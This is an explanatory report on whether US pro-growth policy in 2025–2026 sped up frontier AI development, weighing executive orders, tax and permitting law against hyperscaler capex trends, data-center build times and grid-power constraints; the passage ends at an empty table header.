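# Did Pro-Growth Government Policy Speed Up Frontier AI Development, 2025 to 2026?

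## What would it mean for policy to have accelerated frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. These companies spent heavily on chips, data centers and electricity throughout 2025 and 2026. In the same period, the US government and several others tried to help them build faster. US presidents signed orders on permitting and nuclear power, Congress cut taxes on investment, and agencies offered public land. This timing is weak evidence that the policies sped up the building, since the companies already had their own reasons to build. The question matters beyond economics because, if the policies did speed up development, people who study how to keep these models safe may have had less time before more capable ones arrived.

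President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines frontier AI training as the development of a model whose performance or computing resources roughly match or surpass the state of the art at the time. The frontier therefore moves as the state of the art improves, and a model can fall behind it without changing. Policy accelerated frontier AI if it made the best models at each date better than they would otherwise have been or, equivalently, made a given level of ability arrive sooner.

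### From money to models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on two numbers. It can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Running 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) gives about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because data centers mix different chips, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

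Before a company can start a training run, it needs money to buy chips, a building with cooling to house them, and power to run it all. According to a guide to the administration's energy programs on the legal-news site Mondaq, data centers for advanced AI routinely need over 100 megawatts, and some are starting to need a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor) or more. The resulting model's capabilities depend on compute, but also on algorithms and data, which land and power policy hardly affects.

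Policy may speed up data-center construction without speeding up frontier AI development. President Trump's July 2025 order on data-center permitting, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Inference means running a finished model for its users. A site used only for inference qualifies just as a training site does, whereas Biden's definition of a frontier data center covered only sites capable of developing a model near the state of the art. Counting every megawatt that policy supported would therefore overstate the effect on frontier development. The count still has some use, because inference earns revenue that pays for training and companies can move some chips between the two.

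### The measures

Opportunity-first policy is government policy that treats AI mainly as a source of growth and national strength and tries to remove obstacles to building it. Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, states this approach plainly. Its aim is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security. The AI Action Plan that followed in July expressed the same approach in the phrase "Build, Baby, Build!", which the law firm Mitchell Williams quotes.

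A measure can be pro-growth overall even if some of its clauses place conditions on companies. In his order, Biden wanted fast construction on federal land, but he also wanted companies to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power and to sign agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute for research and evaluations on their models. Trump revoked the whole order in July 2025, but his own permitting law of December 2026 also has a condition. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centers will need plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply.

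The policies differ even more in legal force than in content. The July 2025 tax law changed what companies owed without requiring an agency to approve each project first. The permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, also changes the rules. It streamlines environmental approvals and limits when and how opponents can challenge a project in court, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

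Executive orders are weaker because a president can give officials tasks and deadlines but cannot appropriate money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) leads with an initiative for loans, grants and tax incentives, but in the order itself that initiative is "subject to the availability of appropriations". Trump's four nuclear orders of May 2025, summarized in the Department of Energy's *9 Key Takeaways from President Trump's Executive Orders on Nuclear Energy* (2025), consist largely of tasks for agencies. So does the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order behind a federal program to apply AI to scientific research.

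The Action Plan has even less force. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes its goals as nonbinding, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, ordered the regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large power users. Stargate, which OpenAI introduced in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), is a private company and belongs on the list only because Trump publicly backed it.

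| Date | Measure | In a line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 14, 2025 | Biden's AI infrastructure order | Federal sites for frontier data centers, with conditions | Federal Register |
| Jan 21, 2025 | Stargate announcement | Private plan to invest $500 billion over four years | OpenAI |
| May 23, 2025 | Four nuclear orders | Faster licensing and testing of reactors | Department of Energy |
| July 4, 2025 | Tax law | Larger immediate deductions for business investment | Public Law 119-21 |
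| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nonbinding goals for AI policy | Ford |
| July 23, 2025 | Data-center permitting order | Quicker federal reviews; end of Biden's order | Federal Register |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Genesis Mission order | Federal program for AI in science | Federal Register |
| June 18, 2026 | FERC's six orders | Grid operators must defend or change rules for large loads | FERC |
| Dec 3, 2026 | Permitting law | Shorter reviews and fewer lawsuits | Neenan |

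### Actual pace minus the pace without the policy

The effect of pro-growth policy is the difference between the actual pace of frontier AI development at some date and the pace at the same date in a world with the same private demand but no such policy. Pace could be measured in H100-equivalents, training compute, or whatever seems best. Nobody can observe what companies would have built without the policy, so it has to be estimated, and that estimate is the counterfactual baseline.

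"Same private demand" means customers' appetite and investors' expectations as they would have been without the policy. Spending can still differ between the two worlds, since otherwise tax cuts would have no effect by definition. If a company orders more chips because the tax law made them cheaper, that counts as an effect of policy, but ordering more because its last model sold well does not. If a president's enthusiasm makes investors more enthusiastic, that also counts in principle, but it is very hard to tell apart from enthusiasm investors would have had anyway.

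"No such policy" is also ambiguous, because the July 2025 order replaced an earlier one that had some of the same aims. Comparing Trump's order with Biden's would test whether looser conditions got more built. The question here is whether federal help mattered, so the baseline has to be a government that did nothing special for AI, without either president's measures.

An analyst can estimate what would have happened without a measure by looking at what companies had planned before it arrived, extending the trend from before 2025, or comparing sites that got help with similar sites that didn't. Extending the trend is the easiest method and probably the most misleading by itself, because it attributes the effects of everything else that changed after January 2025 to policy.

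It also matters whether policy raises computing capacity once or makes it grow faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that capacity would double every twelve months without policy support. A one-time 10% increase in capacity would bring every later milestone forward by the same 12 × log₂(1.1) months, or about seven weeks. If policy instead shortened the doubling time to eleven months, capacity would be only 6.5% above the baseline after one year, but 13% above it after two years and 29% after four, and the gap would keep widening.

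The first is a gain in level and the second is a higher growth rate. They look nearly the same in data from only 2025 to 2026. Most of the measures in the table resemble the first. For example, a permit that arrives three months early saves that time only once. To raise the growth rate, a government would have to keep clearing obstacles as fast as the companies ran into new ones.

### The scarcest input

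Even a measure that works exactly as its authors intended can leave the pace where it was. Take a company with chips and buildings for 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity but power for only 0.7. It can run 0.7 gigawatts. Give it faster building permits, so that it now has buildings for 1.2 gigawatts, and it can still run 0.7. Give it another 0.1 gigawatts of power and it can run 0.8. Power is the binding constraint here, the scarcest input, which sets the pace for everything else:

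usable capacity = the smallest of (chips, buildings, power)

Adding enough power also changes what limits the company. An extra 0.4 gigawatts would let it use only 0.3 more, because it has enough chips and buildings for only 1 gigawatt. A gain for one company may also not raise the industry's total compute. If chips are scarce everywhere, more power at a site in Texas may only draw chips that would have gone to Ohio or Norway.

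The formula is too strict in that it leaves out how companies adapt to shortages. A company that can't get enough grid power can install gas turbines on site, build where the grid has spare capacity, or buy chips that do more work per watt. These options all take money or time, so shortages still hold companies back, but less than the minimum rule alone implies.

A measure's name doesn't settle which input it affects. Environmental permitting affects power as well as buildings, because power plants, pipelines and transmission lines need permits too. In December 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters, according to CBS News, that over a trillion dollars of approved and funded projects were "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up". He was promoting a bill and talking about projects of all kinds, so the figure can't be taken as a measure of delayed AI capacity. But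 if he was right about even some of the power projects, permitting reform can also be a form of power policy.

### How long things take

Buildings and power plants take time to complete. A measure can therefore increase the compute available in 2026 only if it shortens one of a project's remaining steps and the rest of the work is finished by the end of that year.

The order Biden signed in January 2025 gives a sense of the timescale. Its planned leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full capacity by December 31, 2027, though operators could switch on part of a site earlier. Even this plan, which was meant to be fast, allowed almost three years from signature to full operation. A project that started from nothing because of a 2025 policy would therefore mostly show up in the figures after 2026.

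For projects already in progress, the effect of faster permitting depends on how much work remained. A data center that needed eighteen months of work after its last federal permit had to have that permit by the end of June 2025 to open by the end of 2026. The permitting order was signed on July 23, so even a permit granted that day would have put the opening in January 2027. With twelve months of work left, the permit could have come as late as the end of December 2025, but some of the order's deadlines were later than that. The Army had 180 days, until January 19, 2026, just to review whether data centers needed a special permit for work in waters and wetlands. Faster permitting also could not have helped sites that already had their permits in July 2025. The order could therefore have helped only a fairly narrow group of projects open by the end of 2026, those that still lacked permits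 in the summer of 2025 but could be finished within about seventeen months.

Measures that act on the last step have more time to make a difference. A finished building waiting for a grid connection benefits as soon as it is connected, so a power rule from mid-2026 could in principle still count. FERC gave the grid operators 60 days, until mid-August, to defend their rules or file changes, but the orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The permitting law had four weeks of 2026 in which to have an effect. The Department of Energy gives October 2027 as the latest date for an advanced reactor supporting AI or other critical infrastructure.

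For capabilities the cutoff falls earlier still, because a company that gets its chips running in December has yet to train anything on them.

A policy can also influence companies before it takes effect, if they expect it. A company that is confident of easier rules next year may order turbines this year. This surely happens sometimes, but it leaves few traces. An executive's later praise for the policy is poor evidence of it, since executives have reasons to praise a government whose goodwill they need.

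### Three tests

Setting aside what companies may have done in expectation of it, a measure sped up frontier AI by the end of 2026 only if it meets three conditions. First, it must have taken effect in time, counting from the day it changed something for a project rather than the day it was signed. Second, it must have eased a binding constraint, so that more of what it supplied meant more computing capacity. Third, the project would have happened later or not at all without the measure, since help can bring forward even a project that was bound to happen.

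Stargate shows how the third test works, and why a date in a table can mislead. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose to announce the project on the new administration's second day. The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX, and none came from the federal government. OpenAI also wrote that day that the buildout was "currently underway, starting in Texas". Because construction had already begun, nothing the administration had done in office could have caused the project to start. But OpenAI was still looking at sites for further campuses across the country, and the announcement doesn't show whether the administration's actions led to those.

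## How much were private companies going to build anyway?

Private companies were already raising their spending on data centers quickly before the new administration took office. The most important here are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, the main hyperscalers, or companies that run very large cloud data centers. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If it had kept growing at its 2024 rate, it would have reached about nine-tenths of what they ended up planning for 2026, but that result depends heavily on which years are used to set the trend.

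### Five years of spending

Charles Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics has tracked cloud companies' capex for ten years. Its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the four companies' total at $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from $251 billion in 2024. The previous year's edition, *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), gives $155 billion for 2023. These totals include finance leases, under which a company acquires servers with debt and pays for them over their useful life. The totals agree with the companies' own accounts. For example, Amazon (2026) reported $131.8 billion of purchases and $2.9 billion of new finance leases for 2025, which add up to the blog's $134.7 billion.

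| $ billion | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 53 | 28 | 32 | over 28 | 141 to 162 |
| 2023 | 53 | 41 | 32 | 28 | 155 |
| 2024 | 84 | 76 | 53 | 39 | 251 |
| 2025 | 135 | 118 | 91 | 72 | 416 |
| 2026 (October guidance) | 220 | 170 | 195 to 205 | 135 to 145 | 720 to 740 |

The 2022 row is the least certain. Microsoft's figure is calculated backwards from its later growth rates. PortfolioSavvy's *Payments to Acquire Property, Plant, and Equipment in USD of Alphabet Inc* reports a 2.43% rise in 2023, which gives Alphabet's 2022 figure. Amazon and Meta both cut spending in 2023, so their 2023 figures are a minimum for 2022. Voronoi's 2022 total of $162 billion includes Oracle, so it is a maximum for the four companies. Total spending was therefore roughly flat from 2022 to 2023 and rose sharply only in 2024.

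Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a lower Bloomberg total for 2025, $359 billion rather than $416 billion. The research organization Epoch AI explains that the companies define capex differently: Microsoft counts new finance leases and equipment it hasn't paid for yet, Meta counts repayments on its leases, and Alphabet counts only cash purchases. Mixing counts can exaggerate growth. Spending would appear to double from Bloomberg's 2025 total to the middle of the 2026 range above, but it grows by about 75% on Fitzgerald's count.

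Capex is also an imperfect measure of American AI capacity. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's 2025 capex, and most of the rest went to things like warehouses and trucks. Companies also spend some of the money abroad. The capex figures exclude capacity that the companies rent, as well as everything built by other companies such as xAI.

### Plans from before the policies

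On January 3, 2025, seventeen days before Trump took office, Microsoft wrote in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) that it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in the fiscal year ending that June, more than half of it in the United States. GeekWire noted that the figure was no great surprise, because Microsoft had already reported $20 billion of capital spending for the quarter ending in September 2024, a rate of $80 billion a year.

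By February 2025 the other three had published estimates of their spending for the calendar year. Amazon's was about $105 billion, Alphabet's $75 billion and Meta's $60 to $65 billion. They couldn't have known the terms of the July tax law or the permitting order, though they may have expected friendlier policy after the 2024 election. Together they planned to spend $240 to $245 billion and actually spent $298 billion, 22% to 24% more.

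Most of the increase came in steps during the year. Alphabet raised its spending forecast from $75 billion to $85 billion in the summer and then, as Fortune (2025) reported, to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October. Meta's forecast had reached $70 billion to $72 billion by its third-quarter outlook, which Earnings Whispers reproduces.

The extra 22% to 24% is not necessarily the effect of policy, because early guidance was already too low before 2025. In October 2024, with less than three months of the year left, Amazon told investors it expected to spend $75 billion that year. It spent $83.9 billion, 12% more.

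Microsoft's case is harder to interpret. In late 2024 it slowed some data-center construction, gave up gigawatts of leases and told investors that its capex growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. It spent more than $145 billion in the fiscal year ending June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Supporters of the policies could cite the timing of the reversal, but Microsoft was also renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time. Fitzgerald, who called the episode "The Big Pause", could not explain it.

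Long lead times also limit how much policy could have changed the 2025 figure. Fitzgerald wrote in February 2025 that the year's capex had been "in process for years", because permitting, construction and grid connections are slow. Google's building didn't speed up noticeably until more than a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most spending in 2025 therefore probably followed from decisions companies made before January of that year. Policy could have had more effect on spending in 2026.

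### Extending the trend

Total capex grew by 62% from 2023 to 2024. Extending that rate gives a simple counterfactual baseline:

baseline in year *t* = $251 billion × (251/155)^(*t* − 2024)

This baseline comes to $407 billion for 2025 and $658 billion for 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was only 2% above it. The October 2026 guidance is $62 to $82 billion, or 9% to 12%, above the baseline. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. If the whole 2026 excess went to AI data centers, it would pay for two to three gigawatts at that price.

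A different choice of years gives a very different answer.

| Trend extended from 2024 | Baseline for 2025 | Baseline for 2026 | 2026 guidance minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 growth, 62% a year | 407 | 658 | +62 to +82 |
| 2022–24 average growth, 24% to 33% a year | 312 to 334 | 389 to 446 | +274 to +351 |
| Same dollar increase as in 2024, $96 billion a year | 347 | 443 | +277 to +297 |
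| Epoch AI's fitted rate, 72% a year | 432 | 743 | −23 to −3 |

(Amounts in billions of dollars.)

There is no excess over the 72% rate, but that rate can't serve as a no-policy baseline. Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly data from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 for the four companies and Oracle. If policy raised spending in 2025, the rate already includes part of that effect.

Starting from 2022 has the opposite problem. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the average includes a year when hardly anyone was building for it and misses much of the private demand that existed by January 2025. That makes the 2023–24 rate the most reasonable of the four, though it is probably a bit high. Some of the growth in 2024 was a rebound, since Amazon's cloud division had cut its capex in 2023 and then more than doubled it. Growth of 62% is also hard to sustain. The four companies' operations brought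 in about $580 billion of cash in 2025, less than the $658 billion they would spend in 2026 under the baseline. Growth might well have slowed without any policy, in which case the gap between the baseline and the outcome would understate the effect of policy.

The companies behind this total also differ widely. If each had kept to its own 2024 growth rate, Amazon would spend $207 billion in 2026, close to the $220 billion it plans. Alphabet would spend $139 billion and Meta $77 billion, far below their plans of around $200 billion and $140 billion. Microsoft would spend $253 billion, but it plans only $170 billion. A federal policy open to all four doesn't easily explain this pattern. A better explanation is that Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, sped up its spending first, and Alphabet and Meta were catching up.

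### How firm the 2026 figure is

The figures for 2026 include spending that companies were committed to in very different degrees. Some of it is under contract, so a company would have to pay even if it changed its mind. Alphabet's annual report lists $149.1 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025, of which $113 billion was short-term and mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory. It also lists $58.5 billion for leases that had not yet begun, mainly on data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the purchase commitments had reached $924 billion by the end of September 2026, about six times their level at the end of 2025. These commitments also cover energy and content licenses over many years, so they aren't all future capex.

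Companies can revise their spending guidance every quarter, so it is only a weak commitment. Forecasts by outsiders don't commit companies to any spending. For example, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

The most quoted 2026 total, about $725 billion, is the top of the guidance range that Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) recorded in April, after first-quarter results. The range changed over the year as follows.

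| 2026 guidance, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 180 to 190 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 125 to 145 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 695 to 725 | 720 to 745 | 720 to 740 |

The apparent $50 billion jump in Microsoft's row between January and April comes from replacing an outsider's guess with the company's own number, because Microsoft gave no calendar-year guidance in January. The July drop came from an accounting change. Microsoft began to assume that its data centers and offices last 25 years instead of 15, and CFO Dive reports that this moves more of its future leases into a category that doesn't count as capex. Only the $5 billion cut in October reflects slower building. Chittum (2026), in *Why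 Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, attributes the slowdown to other firms delivering capacity late.

Without Microsoft, the midpoint of the range rose 11%, from $505 billion in January to $560 billion in October. The four companies together spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than in all of 2025. If they spent about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, they would reach the bottom of their combined range.

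### Why the plans rose

The companies talked about customers when they explained their plans to investors. When Alphabet raised its guidance in April, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, cited "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources" (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tied the $200 billion plan to strong demand for existing services and to opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Meta (2026) gave its AI laboratory and its core business as the reasons.

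The sales figures support them. A cloud company's backlog is the money customers have contracted to pay for services it has yet to deliver. In autumn 2025, Google Cloud had a backlog of $155 billion, Amazon's cloud division had $200 billion, and Microsoft as a whole had $392 billion (S&P Global, 2025). By April 2026, Google Cloud's had roughly tripled to $462 billion. Quartz (2026) put Microsoft's at $678 billion in July.

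Revenue also grew faster. Amazon's cloud sales rose 24% in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, 39% in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the year to that quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". A company with more demand than it can meet has good reason to build more, whatever the government does.

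None of these explanations mentions a federal policy. That is weak evidence that the companies would have built anyway, because a tax saving can make a project more attractive even if nobody mentions it when discussing demand. Alphabet's annual report mentions the July 2025 tax law, including its faster write-offs for capital spending, in connection with taxes and cash flow, but not in its passage on the planned increase in capex.

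The timing of the revisions suggests that the 11% rise in guidance during 2026 was a response to sales. By January 2026 the companies had known the terms of the tax law for six months and those of the permitting order for almost as long, so their guidance for the year should already have reflected both. The main federal change between then and October was FERC's June orders, which left tariffs as they were. The tax law could have contributed to the larger increase, from $416 billion in 2025 to more than $640 billion in the January guidance.

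Policy may also have raised cloud revenue. Some of the backlog comes from AI developers that pay their cloud bills with investors' money, and official backing for projects like Stargate may have encouraged those investors to put in more. This probably explains little of Microsoft's latest growth, since Hood said the backlog's increase over the previous quarter came from companies other than the frontier laboratories.

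Higher prices could also raise capex without adding computing capacity. Amazon listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its outlook in February 2026. In explaining their spending, the companies didn't separate higher chip prices from larger orders, so part of the excess over the baseline may reflect higher prices rather than more capacity. Chip prices matter because chips and other equipment account for most of the spending. Servers and networking made up about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft put about two-thirds of its capex for the April–June quarter into short-lived assets, mainly processors. Policies on land and permits directly affect the remaining third, though the companies can't use the chips without buildings to house them.

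### Sites already under way

Individual data centers provide a check that doesn't depend on accounting. Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2025 it expected five sites to pass 1 gigawatt of total power in the first seven months of 2026. The sites it tracked took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

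These numbers suggest a latest possible start date for each site. If every site needed at least a year, construction must have started at least twelve months before the date Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 gigawatt. The third column of the table lists this latest start date for every site except Abilene. For Abilene it lists an earlier date, January 21, 2025, when OpenAI said building was under way.

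| Site and builder or main user | 1 gigawatt expected (as of November 2025) | Latest construction start | Begun before January 20, 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | January 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | February 2025 | Probably not |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | March 2025 | Probably |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | May 2025 | Unclear |
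| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July 2026 | January 2025 | Yes |

Microsoft's Fairwater site isn't in the table because Epoch AI gave no 1-gigawatt date for it. Epoch expected the first phase to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be running by September 2027.

The expected dates were too early. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put Colossus 2 first at about 946 megawatts, so none of the five had reached 1 gigawatt. The actual build times are therefore longer than Epoch AI's range suggests. The latest start dates don't change, because Epoch AI had measured its build times up to the dates it expected then.

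The start dates are approximate too. Epoch AI dates construction from local permits or the first land clearing visible by satellite, which clouds can hide. Measuring from then also leaves out earlier steps, such as buying the land and applying for power.

At least two of the five sites, and probably three, were under construction before the administration could have done anything to start them, though policy could still have helped to finish them. The most important exception is Colossus 2, which xAI seems to have started just after the inauguration and which had close to a gigawatt running about nineteen months later. So a site that began because of a policy in early 2025 could have been in use well before the end of 2026, if its builder could get the chips and the power.

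## Was electricity what held back US data centers?

Electricity determined how soon a data center could open if it needed a large new grid connection in a crowded region. It probably slowed frontier AI less than the length of the connection queues suggests, because the richest developers could often pay to get around the problem. Many people came to see electricity as the main limit on AI in 2025 and 2026 because data centers can be built faster than the grid can expand. Builders can often finish a large data center in one to two years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

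### How a site ends up waiting

Interconnection is the study, approval and construction that a power user or power plant needs before it can join the grid. The utility first models whether its lines and substations could serve the new site at peak demand, even if some equipment failed. Often they could not serve a large load, meaning a single site that draws tens of megawatts or more. The utility then has to plan and build upgrades before it can switch the site on.

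American utilities had little recent experience meeting fast-growing demand. According to Anthropic, US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

After approval, the upgrades have to wait for equipment. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, used to take two to two and a half years to arrive and now take four or five, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) report in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that buyers of gas turbines wait four to seven years. That delays both new power plants for the grid and the plants that data centers build for themselves.

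A region with enough power lines may still have too few power plants to meet peak demand. An AI training site runs day and night, so it adds nearly its whole load during the few very hot or cold hours when other customers use the most power. The same grid may have plenty of spare power the rest of the year.

| Place | Typical wait | Who waits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 5 to 7 years | Data centers | Qu and colleagues |
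| East Texas and Georgia | 3 years | Power plants | Newkirk and colleagues |
| US states overall | 2.5 to 5 years | Power plants | Newkirk and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | Over 10 years in some reports | Data centers | Qu and colleagues |

The power-plant figures are medians for 2018 to 2023, measured from the first request to commercial operation, so they include construction time. Newkirk and colleagues use them as a stand-in for data centers, which makes them better for comparing regions than for predicting when a particular site will open. NYU DRI reports that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-center connections, so for a time the wait in Ohio had no end date.

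### Signs of a shortage

The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that the company's main problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Otherwise, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" (Redmondmag, *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs*, 2025). He said that this, rather than chip supply, was his problem at the time. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* describes the shortage as one of suitable data centers with enough power and water.

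A chief executive has little to gain from admitting that expensive chips are idle, so the statement is fairly credible. But he was describing a shortage of finished buildings with power, which slow construction could partly explain. Some of Microsoft's shortage may also have come from giving up leases about a year earlier, rather than from limits on the grid.

The other main evidence comes from PJM, the regional grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year, and it tries to buy enough that a shortage would cut off customers only about once in ten years. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of that target for the year starting in June 2028. It had also fallen short in the previous auction. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction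 Report* (2025) put that shortfall at 6,623 megawatts, and PJM's latest count is 6,516. These were the first region-wide shortfalls in its history.

| Year starting in June | Reserve bought | Reserve target | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $29 |
| 2025 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $270 |
| 2026 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $329 |
| 2027 | 14.9% | 20.0% | $333 |
| 2028 | 14.7% | 20.0% | $325 |

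The figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve is the spare capacity above expected peak demand. The last two prices were at a cap that federal regulators had approved. PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest price would have been about $555 in most of the region, but that the auction would have bought only 77 more megawatts. The estimate uses sellers' existing offers, so higher prices might still bring more supply over several years. In the short run, there weren't enough plants. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added just 525 megawatts to the auction.

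Data centers caused only part of the latest shortfall. Forecast peak demand rose by about 1,400 megawatts between the last two auctions, mainly because of large loads, but the amount PJM had to buy rose by 3,613 megawatts. Most of the difference arose because PJM decided to require more capacity for each megawatt of demand.

PJM had met its target for every month of 2025 and 2026, though PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) shows a margin of only 139 megawatts. The shortfalls begin in June 2027, and PJM notes that it may be able to serve everyone even then, with more risk. So the auctions can't show that a lack of power plants kept any data center closed in 2026. The coming shortage could still have had an indirect effect that year if utilities refused new customers because they expected it.

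Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centers. This explanation fits the evidence for 2025 and 2026 better than a national shortage of generation does.

Other evidence is weaker. NYU DRI reports that by the spring, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and it blames power equipment. But projects also slip for other reasons, and some companies announce more than they mean to build. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing capacity, but it assumes this rather than testing it.

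Qu and colleagues estimate that 10–15% of the world's data centers would still be waiting for connections in 2030 if countries kept expanding their grids as they do now. That would be a serious delay, but most of the planned capacity would still be running.

### The case that power was a smaller problem

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a newsletter, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought (listed in Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). Epoch AI's later guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), gives reasons to think that US power supply will "probably" keep up with AI.

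Ostrovsky mainly argues that electricity costs little compared with the hardware it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to pay far more than usual for power. Those higher prices lead suppliers to build capacity they wouldn't have built at normal prices. US generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, so the lack of growth doesn't show that the country can't build more. Ostrovsky adds that companies can install gas turbines quickly, use solar power and batteries, cut their demand at peak times, or link several data centers for one training run.

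The growth of the largest sites supports this view. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity in a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If power had been a hard limit on the leading companies, that growth should have stalled. But it might have been faster with easier grid connections, and Ostrovsky accepts that AI companies "have been bottlenecked by connection points to the grid".

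So the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. A company can eventually get power if it pays enough, but a data center that opens in 2028 adds no computing capacity in 2026. The question for 2025 and 2026 is how much sooner a company could get power by paying more, and how much that would cost.

### What early power is worth

Newkirk and colleagues developed a way to compare slow, cheap power with fast, expensive power. They take the full cost of a power system and add the value of the computing that the company loses while it waits:

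speed-adjusted cost = (cost of power system + value of lost computing) / electricity delivered

They discount all three amounts, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour next year counts for less than one today. They value the lost computing at $2.40 an hour, the market price for renting one H100. A company whose own work is worth less than that would do better to rent out its chips.

The paper's method gives rough numbers for a 1-gigawatt site. In its model, 100,000 H100s need a site of about 131 megawatts, so 1 gigawatt could support about 763,000. At $2.40 per chip per hour, those chips would produce $16 billion of computing a year. If the site drew its full gigawatt all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $0.5 billion at 5.5 cents each, the grid price the paper uses for Houston. At 27 cents, the paper's estimate for off-grid solar power and batteries in West Texas,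 the electricity would cost $2.4 billion. A real site would draw somewhat less power.

| For a 1-gigawatt site | H100 worth $2.40 an hour | H100 worth $1.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|
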